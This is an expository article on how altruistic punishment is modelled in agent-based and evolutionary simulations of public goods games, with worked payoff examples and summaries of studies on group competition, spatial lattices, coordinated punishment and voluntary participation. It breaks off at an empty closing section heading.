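# Altruistic punishment in agent-based simulations and how it goes wrong

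## What altruistic punishment is and how it is simulated

Altruistic punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who has not cooperated, with no material gain in return. A passenger who confronts a fare-dodger on a city bus does something close to this, because the confrontation is unpleasant and any benefit goes almost entirely to other people. Economists, biologists and anthropologists study such behaviour in experiments on people and in computer simulations because it may help explain how large groups of unrelated people cooperate.

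The usual setting is the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they paid in. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment on 182 male volunteers at a German university, used four players, 20 money units each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 32 units. If one keeps all 20 units while the others pay in everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they pay in, so a player who cares only about money pays in nothing, and a group of such players stays at 20 each.

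In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment that added a second stage to this game. After seeing what the others contributed, players could pay to have a co-player fined, but they did not receive the fine. Groups played six rounds without the punishment stage and then six with it, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two players met twice. According to Sigmund's 2007 review, *Punish or perish?*, players contributed slightly over half of their endowment on average without punishment, and contributions fell over the rounds. With punishment, the average started close to 60 per cent and rose quickly to almost 100.

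The reshuffling makes this hard to explain as far-sighted self-interest. A fine may well turn a defector into a cooperator, but the punisher will never meet that player again, so the benefit goes to strangers. Prompt feedback doesn't seem to matter much either. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a variant in which the experimenters withheld information until after the last period, and the level of punishment did not change significantly. Fehr and Gächter attribute the behaviour to negative emotions towards defectors. That may explain why people punish in the moment, but it leaves open how a disposition that costs them money could have spread, if behaviour that benefits the individual tends to spread by inheritance or imitation.

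*The Puzzle of Human Cooperation*, a reply to Fehr and Gächter, argues that they dismissed the older explanations of cooperation (kinship, reciprocity and reputation) for the wrong reasons and that there may be no paradox. For example, people might bring into the laboratory habits that benefit them among neighbours they meet again. Some of the cooperation in anonymous one-shot games may also come from confusion about the rules, which *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* raises as a possible explanation alongside real concern for others. These doubts about laboratory behaviour don't apply to a simulation, where the modeller can give the agents no memory, reputation or relatives and see whether punishing still spreads.

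### The payoffs, and one group of five

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, gave the game a form simple enough to work by hand. An agent either contributes a fixed amount c or contributes nothing. Cooperators contribute. Defectors do not. Punishers contribute and also fine every defector in their group. Take a group of N agents with n contributors (punishers included), p punishers and d defectors. Then:

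- a defector earns rcn/N − βp
- a cooperator earns rcn/N − c
- a punisher earns rcn/N − c − γd

r is the multiplier, β is the fine each punisher imposes on each defector, and γ is the fee the punisher pays for each fine. Nobody receives the fine or the fee.

Hauert and colleagues use N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 1 in their main example. If four of the five agents contribute, the pot of 4 grows to 12 and each agent's share is 2.4. The defector keeps all of its share, and each contributor is left with 1.4 after subtracting its contribution of 1. Now suppose that two of the four contributors are punishers.

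| | No punishers | Two punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Each plain cooperator | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Each punisher | – | 1.1 |
| Group total | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Punishment has moved the defector from the highest payoff in the group to the lowest. It has also reduced the group's total payoff by 2.6 (2 in fines and 0.6 in fees), although the number of contributors is unchanged. If the fines turn the defector into a contributor, the group will earn 10 a round from then on and recover the 2.6 within two rounds. If they do not, the group will lose another 2.6 each round. The highest payoffs now go to the plain cooperators, who are second-order free riders because they cooperate but leave the punishing to others.

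Agents in these models copy one another across a whole population, however, so whether a type spreads depends on its average payoff over all the groups it might land in. In the group above, an unpunished defector earns 1 more than a cooperator. Averaged over a large population, it earns only 0.4 more, because a cooperator's group always includes its own contribution, of which it gets back r/N = 0.6. If punishers make up a share w of the population, a defector meets an average of 4w of them among its four co-players and loses 4w in fines. Defectors therefore earn less than plain cooperators once 4w exceeds 0.4, which happens when punishers make up more than a tenth of the population.

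Punishers need more than that, because punishing lowers their own payoff. By the same calculation, in a large population of only punishers and defectors, a punisher earns 3.6w − 1.6 on average and a defector earns −1.6w. The two are equal at w ≈ 0.31. Below that level, defectors earn more and punishers dwindle; above it, the reverse happens. A lone punisher among defectors will therefore, on average, earn less than they do and fail to spread.

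### How a run proceeds

A run begins with a population of agents, 100 in the example of Hauert and colleagues, each carrying one strategy. The program then goes through a cycle:

1. It draws five agents at random to form a group. Any agent may meet any other, with no fixed neighbours, which is what makes the population well-mixed.
2. The agents play. Cooperators and punishers pay in, and everyone gets a share of the multiplied pot.
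3. Each punisher fines each defector in the group, and the program subtracts the fines and the fees.
4. The program picks an agent and compares its payoff with that of another agent, the role model.
5. If the role model has done better, the agent tends to take over its strategy.
6. With a small probability μ (0.01 in this example) the agent instead switches to another strategy regardless of payoff. Modellers call this a mutation, though it need have nothing to do with genes and can stand for someone trying something new.
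7. The cycle starts again, for as many steps as the modeller can afford.

Steps 4 to 6 make up the imitation dynamics, which vary between models. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, by Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), an agent always copies a role model with a higher payoff, never copies one with a lower payoff, and chooses at random if the two are equal. A lead of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a lead of 2. In the 2007 model, the chance that others will copy an agent rises linearly with its payoff, so small leads matter little. Models also differ in which payoffs they compare. Traulsen and colleagues use each type's average over all possible groups. In *Revisiting institutional punishment in the $N$-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024), an agent compares what it has just earned with what the role model has just earned in a different group, so the result depends partly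 on which groups the two happened to be drawn into.

Strategies can also spread through reproduction instead of imitation. In Hetzer and Sornette's *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (2013), each agent has a contribution level and a propensity to punish, both on a continuous scale, and it fines others in proportion to how far their contributions fall short of its own. Agents that earn too little to meet a fixed minimum of consumption die, successful ones leave more offspring, and crossover and mutation mix the traits. Hetzer and Sornette leave out antisocial punishment, the fining of those who cooperate, although it occurs in the experimental data to which they fit the model. No run of the model can therefore show agents punishing in this way.

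### Why not just solve the equations?

Much of this field does not use simulated agents. The standard tool is the replicator equation, in which the share of each type grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its average payoff and the population's average. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014) point out in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* that the equation describes an idealised case with an infinite population, perfect mixing, and no chance in anyone's decisions. An agent-based simulation tracks a finite number of individuals.

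One consequence is that types can go extinct. Adami and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Under the replicator equation, the population cycles forever from nearly all scissors to nearly all rock to nearly all paper. In their run with 1,024 agents, the swings grew until two of the types died out, leaving only scissors. Chance determines which type survives, and without mutation the others cannot return.

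Drift is another difference between the equation and a finite population. When there are no defectors to fine, punishers and plain cooperators earn the same, so in the equation their shares stay constant. In a finite population the shares wander because agents with equal payoffs copy one another at random, and one type may eventually replace the other by chance. According to Traulsen and colleagues, a newcomer needs M attempts on average to take over a population of size M, so a single plain cooperator in a population of 100 has about a one in a hundred chance of replacing the punishers.

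Chance can also carry a population across a threshold. The 31 per cent mark worked out above is a separatrix, a boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes. In the equation, a population with 30 per cent punishers always ends in universal defection. In a simulation with 100 agents, chance in who copies whom can take the population past the mark if just two more agents switch to punishing. In the 2024 study of institutional punishment, four runs with 10,000 agents differed very little from the numerical solution of the equations when the starting mix was far from the separatrix. The finite size of a population is therefore often no great obstacle by itself to using equations, except near a separatrix or where payoffs are tied.

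If mutation is rare enough, each mutant either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population is then almost always uniform, and its history reduces to a series of jumps between uniform states, such as from all defectors to all punishers. One can calculate the probabilities of these jumps exactly. Traulsen and colleagues require μM² to be far below 1, which for M = 100 agents means a mutation rate μ well under one in ten thousand. Hauert and colleagues found in their simulations that the approximation still held at rates of about 1/M, which is one in a hundred for the same population.

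Under the always-copy-the-better rule, only the ranking of payoffs matters in this limit. Traulsen and colleagues therefore get the same long-run result for any values of r, β and γ that keep the ranking the same. A modeller who doubled the fine without changing the ranking would see no effect, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion about fines.

Higher mutation rates change the result. With the parameters from the group of five and every agent required to play, defectors take over when mutation is rare, even if punishers are present. At μ = 0.5, plain cooperators are the most common type. Mutation keeps producing defectors, so punishers keep giving up some of their own payoff to fine them, which gives cooperators an advantage over both. At around μ = 0.2, the population can settle in either of two states, one mostly cooperators and the other mostly defectors, and chance can move it between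 them.

Mutation rates that high would be absurd for genes, but Traulsen and colleagues defend them for people because about 20 per cent of players cooperate in compulsory games without punishment, even though defecting earns more. Treating this as exploration is debatable, since some of those players may simply have wanted to cooperate. With three strategies and μ = 0.5, mutation alone guarantees each type a sixth of the population, so part of the cooperation in such a run results from the mutation rate the modeller chose.

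### What counts as a pathological outcome

An outcome is pathological if punishment dies out, destabilises cooperation, enforces a harmful rule or lowers social welfare. Social welfare is the total or average payoff of all agents, after subtracting what they lose by punishing and being punished. Detecting all four problems requires more than one measure.

The easiest outcome to check is whether punishment dies out, which can be seen from the share of punishers, but the simulation has to run for a long time. Hauert and colleagues started some of their compulsory games with a population of punishers, and defectors eventually took over, so stopping those runs early would have led to a false report of success.

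The natural measure of cooperation is the share of cooperators. Punishers also contribute, but many studies plot them separately, so the level of contribution is the sum of the two shares. Averaging this level over time can mislead, because a population that alternates between full contribution and none can have the same average as one that stays at half. Telling them apart requires looking at how the run changes over time, and useful figures for this are how long a cooperative phase lasts and how often it collapses.

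A harmful rule can score very well on every measure so far, with plentiful punishers, nearly full compliance, and no change for thousands of rounds. The harm is visible only by comparing payoffs with those of a population that does not follow the rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested the theoretical result that punishment can stabilise any norm, cooperative or not, by having people play a contribution game in which contributing was inefficient.

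Measuring social welfare also requires a comparison, usually with the same game played without punishment. By that standard, peer punishment, in which individuals fine one another after the game, often fails. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, write that it is effective in promoting cooperation but that its costs often exceed the benefits for the group. Fehr and Gächter's players also usually earned less on average in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without it, even though they contributed more. Sigmund adds that the loss should shrink once most players cooperate and the threat of a fine is enough to deter defection, though six rounds may be too few to show this.

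## Why punishers lose to cooperators who do not punish

In the group of five above, the plain cooperators finished ahead of the punishers because only the punishers paid to impose fines. Agents that copy higher earners will therefore tend to keep cooperating but stop punishing. Once too few punishers remain to deter anyone, defecting again earns more than cooperating, and cooperation disappears too. Theorists are still working on this second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for instance, analyses whether a multiplier that varies with the make-up of the group can ease it.

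Most proposed solutions give punishers some advantage to offset their losses from punishing. Punishing is still a net loss to the punisher in some of these models, but in others the punisher gains overall, so the punishment is no longer altruistic.

### How large the handicap is

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*, start from a group in which a share x of the members contribute without punishing, a share y contribute and punish, and the rest defect. Contributing costs c and produces a benefit b, which the whole group shares. In a group of n, each punisher pays k/n to take p/n from each defector. So k is roughly what a punisher would pay if everyone else defected, and p is what a defector would lose if everyone else punished. The expected payoffs are:

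- a contributor earns b(x + y) − c
- a defector earns b(x + y) − py
- a punisher earns b(x + y) − c − k(1 − x − y)

The first term is the same for all three, so it doesn't affect comparisons within the group. Contributors do better than defectors when py exceeds c. If c = 0.2 and p = 0.8, this requires more than 25 per cent punishers. As in the earlier example, punishers need a larger share to do better than defectors. If k = 0.2 and there are no plain contributors, they need more than 40 per cent.

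A punisher's payoff is lower than a contributor's by k(1 − x − y), which is k times the share of defectors. That gap is 0.1 when half the group defects and 0.002 when one member in a hundred does. An unpunished defector's payoff is higher than a contributor's by c, however rare defectors are. The 2003 model relies on this asymmetry. Where punishment already works, there is little left to punish, so even a weak force in favour of punishers might be enough to sustain them.

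Some force must still keep punishers from declining. Even a payoff gap of 0.002 favours contributors who do not punish, and when there are no defectors, the two types drift at random until punishers may be too few to stop the next defector.

### Competition between groups

The force that Boyd and his co-authors chose was conflict between groups. Their simulation has 128 groups. One starts with nothing but punishers and the other 127 with nothing but defectors, and the run lasts 2,000 periods. *Model 11*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the simulation with the same parameter values, breaks each period into five stages:

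1. Contributors and punishers contribute, except that 2 per cent of the time they defect by mistake.
2. Punishers fine everyone in their group who defected, whether on purpose or not.
3. Each agent compares its payoff with that of another agent, who comes from its own group 99 per cent of the time and from a different group 1 per cent of the time. The higher the other agent's payoff, the likelier it is to copy that agent.
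4. The groups pair off at random, and each pair fights with a probability of 0.015. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.
5. One agent in a hundred switches to another type at random.

A group's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between the other group's share of defectors and its own. A group of punishers who defect by mistake 2 per cent of the time will therefore beat a group of defectors 99 times out of 100. The members of a defeated group need not die, since they might scatter and join the winners.

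The conflict rate of 0.015, which is meant to match estimates for small-scale societies, gives each group a fight about once in 67 periods. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast things go wrong inside the groups. In the tutorial every agent has a baseline payoff of 1, and contributing brings no benefit except in fights. Without punishers, a contributor has 0.8 and a defector 1, and under the copying rule the ratio of contributors to defectors halves in about six periods. In a group of contributors and punishers where only mistakes are left to punish, punishers trail by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, and their ratio to contributors takes about 275 periods to halve. A fight every 67 periods comes far too late to save unpunished cooperation, but it can offset the slow loss of punishers. (Mutation adds some defectors and speeds up the loss, especially as the punishers approach the 25 per cent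 mark, where defectors earn nearly as much as contributors and linger.)

The tutorial gives the following levels of cooperation, averaged over the second half of a single run in each setting.

| Setting | Share contributing or punishing |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 0.84 |
| Groups of 32 | 0.70 |
| Groups of 32, no punishment | 0.10 |
| Groups of 32, no conflict between groups | 0.16 |
| Groups of 32, mixing raised from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.42 |

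Mutation alone would produce roughly the 0.10 in the third row, so conflict without punishment achieves almost nothing in groups of this size. Punishment without conflict does little better. In the groups of four, punishers were only a slight majority of those who cooperated. Second-order free riders therefore survive in this model, and conflict only stops them from taking over. The original study averaged ten runs for each setting, tested groups of up to 256, and found that cooperation could last in groups of about 100.

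The original study also found conditions under which cooperation fails, and the payoffs explain most of them. Deterrence requires the share of punishers to exceed c/p, so weaker fines mean that more punishers are needed. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, half the group must punish, and if it falls to 0.2, even a group made up entirely of punishers cannot make defecting worse than contributing. When errors are frequent, punishers keep losing payoff even if there are no real defectors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, their handicap is 0.02 and their ratio to contributors halves in under 60 periods, sooner than the average group gets into a fight. More mixing makes the groups more alike, which weakens selection through fights. If groups never replace one another, as in the fourth row, nothing offsets the punishers' losses.

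A fixed cost of monitoring is perhaps the most damaging assumption, because it removes the asymmetry on which the argument depends. A punisher who bears this cost whether or not anyone defects will always trail contributors by the same amount. The 2003 simulations sustained less cooperation under this assumption. Real monitoring seems likely to have some cost even in an orderly group, so leaving out the fixed cost favours punishers but makes the model less realistic.

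The rule for deciding fights also favors punishers because it counts only defectors, so a group is no weaker when its members give up much of their payoff to punish. Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, replaced the simulation with a differential equation for a very large number of very large groups and tried several rules for deciding fights. When the share of punishers decided them, the results resembled those of 2003. When average payoff decided them, strengthening punishment sometimes lowered the long-run average payoff at intermediate strengths before raising it at higher ones. A higher cost of punishing could even increase the share of punishers while lowering the population's average payoff.

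Whether human groups ever competed in this way is a separate dispute. The model requires that groups differ substantially in how cooperative they are and that people reliably learn cooperation from one another. The tutorial cites evidence for the first requirement and against the second.

### Fixed neighbours

Punishers can survive without fighting between groups if agents stay in one place. In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) put each agent on a square lattice with four permanent neighbours. The agent plays in five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and adds up the payoffs. Neighbours then tend to copy it if it has earned more than they have. Besides cooperators, defectors and punishers, the model includes agents that defect and also fine other defectors.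 These usually die out quickly, though they can live alongside punishers when fining reduces their own payoff very little.

In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, defectors win, but on the lattice punishers can win even though they still earn less than a cooperator with the same neighbours. In one run with r = 4.4 and a fine equal to its cost (both 0.1), the four types started at random positions, and defectors led after 10 rounds. By round 100, cooperators had formed clusters and taken the lead. By round 500, cooperators and punishers held separate territories with defectors between them. By round 2,000, the cooperators were gone, and a few defectors survived among a large majority of punishers.

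Punishers survive because they are separated from cooperators. The two rarely meet, so the cooperators' higher payoff in a mixed group hardly matters. The outcome depends on how well each group holds its border against defectors, and punishers hold theirs better. Defectors take over the cooperators' territory, and punishers then take it from the defectors.

Punishers have an advantage over cooperators only while defectors are around, and a large fine soon eliminates defectors. Cooperators and punishers then earn the same, and their clusters merge and shift by chance. Helbing and colleagues had to run some of these cases for up to ten million rounds on a lattice of 160,000 agents. In a shorter run, the two types would have appeared to coexist. Helbing and colleagues report that the punishers win in the end because they are in the majority by the time the defectors disappear. But if only chance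 is at work, a type that holds 70 per cent of the sites should win about seven times in ten, so a majority does not guarantee a win. Rare mutations make the punishers' victory more certain and much faster, because they keep producing defectors, which put cooperators at a disadvantage again.

*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) finds a similar role for defectors in a model that combines punishment with two kinds of reciprocity. Punishing reciprocators coexist stably with unconditional defectors, who keep unconditional cooperators from invading. In both models, removing the last defectors would leave the punishers unprotected against second-order free riders.

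The lattice result is fairly robust to who neighbours whom. It holds in groups of up to 25, and on random networks in which everyone still has four neighbours. But the fine must be large enough relative to the cost of punishing, since at low fines and low r the defectors eliminate everyone else. Interactions must also stay local. Helbing and colleagues expect universal defection again as groups grow towards the whole population, and suggest that communities beyond a certain size need laws and police. Fixed neighbours are therefore a poor explanation for punishment among strangers, which Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups were meant to represent.

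### Coordinated punishment

In all the models so far, punishers act alone and fine every defector they meet, even when far outnumbered. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, object that people don't behave like this. In the ethnographic accounts they cite, people gossip first and punish when enough others agree that it is justified and likely to work.

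Their model, which they solve by calculation, has groups of 18 that stay together for 25 periods on average. In the first period, willing punishers signal their willingness, which lowers their payoff by 1.5 times as much as cooperating does. If at least τ others have also signalled, they cooperate and jointly punish anyone who defects. Otherwise they defect and punish nobody. Members who have been punished cooperate from then on to avoid further punishment. Each punisher's loss from punishing is inversely proportional to the square of the number of punishers, so four punishers acting together each lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, or a quarter in total.

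Because of the threshold, a second-order free rider can lose by not punishing. Suppose τ is 3 and a group contains exactly four willing punishers. If one of them stops punishing, the other three are too few for a quorum, so punishment ends and all four lose the benefits of cooperation, as does the rest of the group. In a group with five or more willing punishers, one can stop at no loss, and in a group with three or fewer, their signals are wasted. Whether punishers spread depends on how common groups with exactly four are. The calculations give a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers in which the two types earn the same on average. When Boyd, Gintis and Bowles add agents that never punish but cooperate from the start wherever there is a quorum, these agents replace the non-punishers and leave the share of punishers about the same.

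Punishers and non-punishers in this mixture do equally well on average, so Boyd, Gintis and Bowles say that the punishment is not altruistic when groups form at random. It may be altruistic when group members are slightly related. Relatedness also lets punishers get started. In a population of non-punishers, a rare punisher is usually the only one in its group, so it bears the cost of signalling and gets no response. With a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, rare punishers can spread if τ is between 1 and 3 and the benefit of cooperating is four times its cost, but not if the benefit is only twice the cost. If the cost of punishing did not fall as more agents joined in, punishers would have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

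Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested something close to this on students. Groups of ten played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each student could contribute up to 50 cents and the experimenters doubled the total. Anyone who chose to punish set a minimum contribution, usually the full 50 cents, and everyone who gave less lost 10 cents for each punisher. A lone defector among full contributors made 90 cents, compared with 50 cents each if everyone contributed fully, so it took four punishers to cancel the 40-cent gain. Each group was treated as a generation and influenced the next, either through written advice that was read aloud or through members who returned to play again. Students could also send one another anonymous messages in every round.

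When punishing cost 1 cent, the number of punishers in each of the four lineages fell to a low level over several generations, then rose and settled between four and five, almost exactly the number needed. In the last three generations of each series, the average number of punishers was 8.2 when punishing was free, 4.2 at 1 cent, 1.0 at 2 cents and 2.6 at 5 cents. Punishing never clearly became established at 2 or 5 cents.

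Players decided whether to punish at the same time as they decided what to contribute, so they paid the cent even if nobody had defected. This resembles the fixed monitoring cost of the 2003 model and may help explain why such a small price deterred people. The groups did not compete with one another, and contributions when punishing cost 1 cent were high even in generations that hardly punished. Although a habit of joint punishment grew from one generation to the next, the experiment does not show that cooperation depended on it. Baum and Richerson also note that shrewd defectors, who held back their money when few others were punishing, earned slightly more than anyone else.

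### Punishers who get something back

A more direct remedy is to let punishers keep some of the fine. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that a punisher might want back the r/5 that each defector in a group of five receives from the punisher's contribution of 1. The egoistic punisher recovers a fraction β of that amount from each defector and pays a cost γ to do so. With r = 3.5 and β = 0.5, it recovers 0.35. If γ is below 0.35, punishing is profitable and plain cooperators lose out.

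Egoistic punishers survive even in a well-mixed population, where ordinary peer punishers do not. On a lattice, they also do well when punishing is slightly unprofitable. In one run with r = 2, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a punisher got back 0.4 and so lost 0.1 on each defector. Defectors wiped out the plain cooperators, and the punishers then wiped out the defectors. When r is 3.5 or more, egoistic punishers sustain cooperation at lower fines and higher costs than altruistic ones. This advantage disappears at r = 2, but the comparison is uneven. At the same β, an altruistic punisher takes β from a defector, while an egoistic one takes only 0.4β. Li and colleagues find that egoistic punishment reaches full cooperation faster when defectors lose the same amount under both.

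They also tried pool punishment, in which punishers pay fixed dues into a common fund before the game. The second-order problem returned, even with compensation. Where all three types survived, cooperators displaced punishers, defectors displaced cooperators, and punishers displaced defectors, in an endless cycle. Raising the fine in this state left the level of cooperation about the same and mostly replaced punishers with plain cooperators, the opposite of what a designer would intend.

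In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) claims that punishment can evolve without outside help. Agents play a public goods game in groups of nine, and cooperators can also pay 1 into a punishment fund, which is multiplied by a factor ρ. Part of the fund is used to fine defectors, and the rest to fine cooperators who have not paid into it. Defectors can set up their own fund to punish cooperators. In a well-mixed population of 10,000, punishing cooperators take over if r and ρ are both large enough.

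Punishers can succeed here because the fund fines cooperators who do not pay into it. Suppose that ρ is 5, that half the fund goes on such fines, and that a plain cooperator's eight co-players include two punishers and two other plain cooperators. The two punishers' dues grow to 10, and 5 of that is spent on fining the three plain cooperators, so each loses 1.67. Paying the dues would have cost each of them 1. If the fund spends too little on fining non-payers, no punishing type evolves. The game therefore solves the second-order problem by including second-order punishment in its rules, and such punishment can stabilise other rules just as well as cooperation.

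Salahshour also examines a version without fines for non-payers, in which the fund returns unspent money to those who paid in. In a group without defectors, each payer gets back ρ times its dues, or five units for every one paid in at ρ = 5, so agents would be expected to pay in. Both versions start with equal numbers of all four types, so they do not show that a few punishers could establish themselves among defectors. For r below nine, universal defection is stable, and so is a population of defectors who punish cooperators. On a lattice, where agents have fixed neighbours, punishment of either kind needed a larger ρ to evolve than in a well-mixed population over much of the range that Salahshour examined, although cooperative punishers beat punishing defectors at lower values of r there.

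### Defectors who start to cooperate

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, think the problem has looked harder than it is because most models leave out the main reason for punishing, which is that people who have been punished often treat the punisher better afterwards. In those models, a fine lowers the defector's payoff, and at best the defector later copies someone more successful. If punishers gain more from this better treatment than they lose by punishing, the argument for group competition is much weaker.

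To test this, Krasnow and colleagues made each punishment take more from the punisher (1) than from the defector (0.9). A cooperator gives up 1 to give every group member a benefit of between 0.2 and 1, depending on the run. Each agent inherits one probability of cooperating by default and another of punishing any given defector, and the two can evolve separately. Agents remember who has punished them and always cooperate when one of those punishers is in their group. Successful agents leave more offspring, which the program scatters at random over the whole population, so groups never compete or replace one another. They ran the simulation 6,000 times, for 10,000 generations each, with groups of 5 to 25.

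In a typical run with groups of five and a benefit of 0.8, the probability of punishing rose from 0.1 to about 0.2, and default cooperation rose to about 90 per cent. Each agent punished only about one defector in five, but a defector still had a 59 per cent chance of being punished by at least one of the other four members. In groups of 20, punishing about one defector in ten was enough for cooperation rates of 90 per cent or more. The probabilities of cooperating and punishing could evolve separately, so second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not punish, could emerge, yet they did not eliminate punishment. When Krasnow and colleagues erased the agents' memory of who had punished them, the average probability of punishing across all settings fell from 0.079 to 0.014, and cooperation nearly vanished in the example run.

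The example run shows why memory matters so much. Two agents could expect to meet about 50 times, so a punisher who gave up 1 unit of payoff to convert a persistent defector stood to receive 0.8 at each later meeting, or up to 40 in all. Krasnow and colleagues have shown that punishing can spread without group selection when people meet again and remember one another. They have not shown this for the anonymous, one-time interactions in the 2003 model. Their punishers can expect to gain from punishing, even if a second-order free rider shares in the returns.

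The result also relies on obedience, which cannot evolve in the simulation. Once punishing is established, obeying is sensible. In a group of five where each member punishes one defection in five, a defector saves 0.2 and loses an expected 0.72 in fines. But if each member punished fewer than about one defection in eighteen, an agent that ignored its fines and kept defecting would do better than one that obeyed, and punishers would gain nothing from fining it. Letting obedience mutate would test whether punishing can still get started against such agents.

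## What changes when agents can opt out

Most of the remedies so far help punishers who are already fairly common or have the support of relatives or a whole group. A lone punisher in a well-mixed population of defectors has none of these advantages and earns less than the defectors. Hauert and colleagues found that rare punishers can still take over a single well-mixed population if agents are free to stay out of the game, even without fights between groups, fixed neighbours or memory.

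An agent that stays out, called a loner, gets a fixed payoff σ and neither contributes to the pot nor receives anything from it. Hauert and colleagues compare this to collecting mushrooms while others hunt together. The program still draws five agents at a time, but only the willing ones play and divide the pot. If only one is willing, there is no game and that agent also gets σ.

In their main example, an agent that stays out earns σ = 1, and the other values are the same as before. When everyone in a group contributes, each earns 2, and when everyone defects, each earns 0. An agent therefore earns more by staying out than by joining a group where everyone defects, but less than in a group where everyone contributes. In general, this ordering requires 0 < σ < (r − 1)c.

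### The cycle without punishers

Without punishment, defectors earn more than cooperators, so they spread. Once everyone defects, they all earn 0, so loners, who stay out and earn 1, take over. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with and also earns 1. By chance, it either disappears or is joined by a second cooperator. When two cooperators play in the same group, their combined contribution of 2 units grows to 6, and each earns 2 after subtracting its contribution, twice what a loner earns. Cooperators then spread, and the cycle starts again.

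Loners also make the groups that play smaller, which weakens the incentive to defect. In a group of five, a contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 unit it contributes. In a group of three it gets back 1, and in a pair 1.5, so contributing in a pair increases its own earnings. A defector paired with a cooperator still earns more than its partner (1.5 against 0.5), but two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If half the players are cooperators and pairs form at random, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. This advantage is temporary because the cooperators' success draws loners back into the game, the groups grow, and players again earn more by defecting.

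### Why small groups make punishing cheap

A punisher loses 0.3 for each defector in its group, so each loner among its co-players leaves one fewer agent it might have to punish. The share of punishers needed for them to do better than defectors falls from about 31 per cent in groups of five to 23 per cent in groups of three, and in pairs there is no threshold. A punisher who meets a defector ends with 1.5 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.2, while two defectors who meet end with 0, so even a single punisher does better than the average defector.

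If mutation is rare, punishers can invade even more easily, because loners will have replaced the last defector before the next mutant appears. A punisher among loners has nobody to fine, so it earns the same as a cooperator would and is just as likely to take over. Its willingness to punish matters only once a defector appears. That defector would earn 2.4 in a group with four cooperators who don't punish, but four punishers fine it a total of 4, leaving it with −1.6, and still earn 1.1 each.

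### How often punishers prevail

For each pair of types, Hauert and colleagues calculated the probability that a single newcomer will take over a uniform population. These are the jumps that matter most:

- a loner replaces defectors with probability 0.25
- a defector replaces cooperators with probability 0.08
- a cooperator or a punisher replaces loners with probability 0.07 each
- a cooperator replaces punishers, or a punisher replaces cooperators, with probability 0.01

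On average, it takes four loners to end a population of defectors and a hundred cooperators to end a population of punishers. The population reaches the punishers' state fairly easily and rarely leaves it. The table shows the percentage of time the population spends in each uniform state in the long run. The last column weights these percentages by the payoff in each state (2 for punishers and cooperators, 1 for loners, 0 for defectors).

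| Setting | Punishers | Cooperators | Loners | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out allowed | 72 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1.81 |
| Opting out allowed, no punishers | – | 39 | 48 | 13 | 1.26 |
| Opting out allowed, punishers also fine loners | 40 | 24 | 28 | 8 | 1.56 |
| Compulsory play | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 |

In the compulsory game, cooperators replace punishers by drift, then defectors replace cooperators. Once everyone defects, the population almost never leaves that state, and everyone earns 0, less than the 1 each could have earned by staying out. Sigmund, one of the model's designers, described it in Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment* as a game between cops and robbers. The robbers win when play is compulsory, but when agents can stay out, "everyone becomes a cop". That overstates the result, since the population still spends more than a quarter of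 its time in other states.

### How the punishers' regime collapses

Punishers lose their dominance through drift. With nobody to punish, plain cooperators can increase by chance. Once punishers make up less than a tenth of the population, defectors do better than plain cooperators, so the next defector to appear can spread. Loners then replace the defectors, and the punishers return after one or more turns of the cycle.

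Hauert and colleagues tried to make punishment more stable by having punishers also fine cooperators who fail to punish, but this made very little difference. A punisher can identify these cooperators only when the group includes a defector they leave unpunished, and when mutation is rare, punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom present together. A larger population helps punishers stay dominant because random drift displaces them less often. In a population of 1,000, they remain dominant through ten times as many newcomers on average as in a population of 100.

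Fining loners reduces contribution overall. It strengthens punishers once they are established, but a punisher who arises among loners now gives up some of its payoff to fine them. Its chance of taking over drops from 0.07 to 0.005, half of what it would be by pure chance. Punishers then dominate the population only 40 per cent of the time, and the share of time in which everyone contributes falls from 86 to 64 per cent. Forcing people to take part thus removes the state from which punishers most easily get started.

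### Fowler's earlier version

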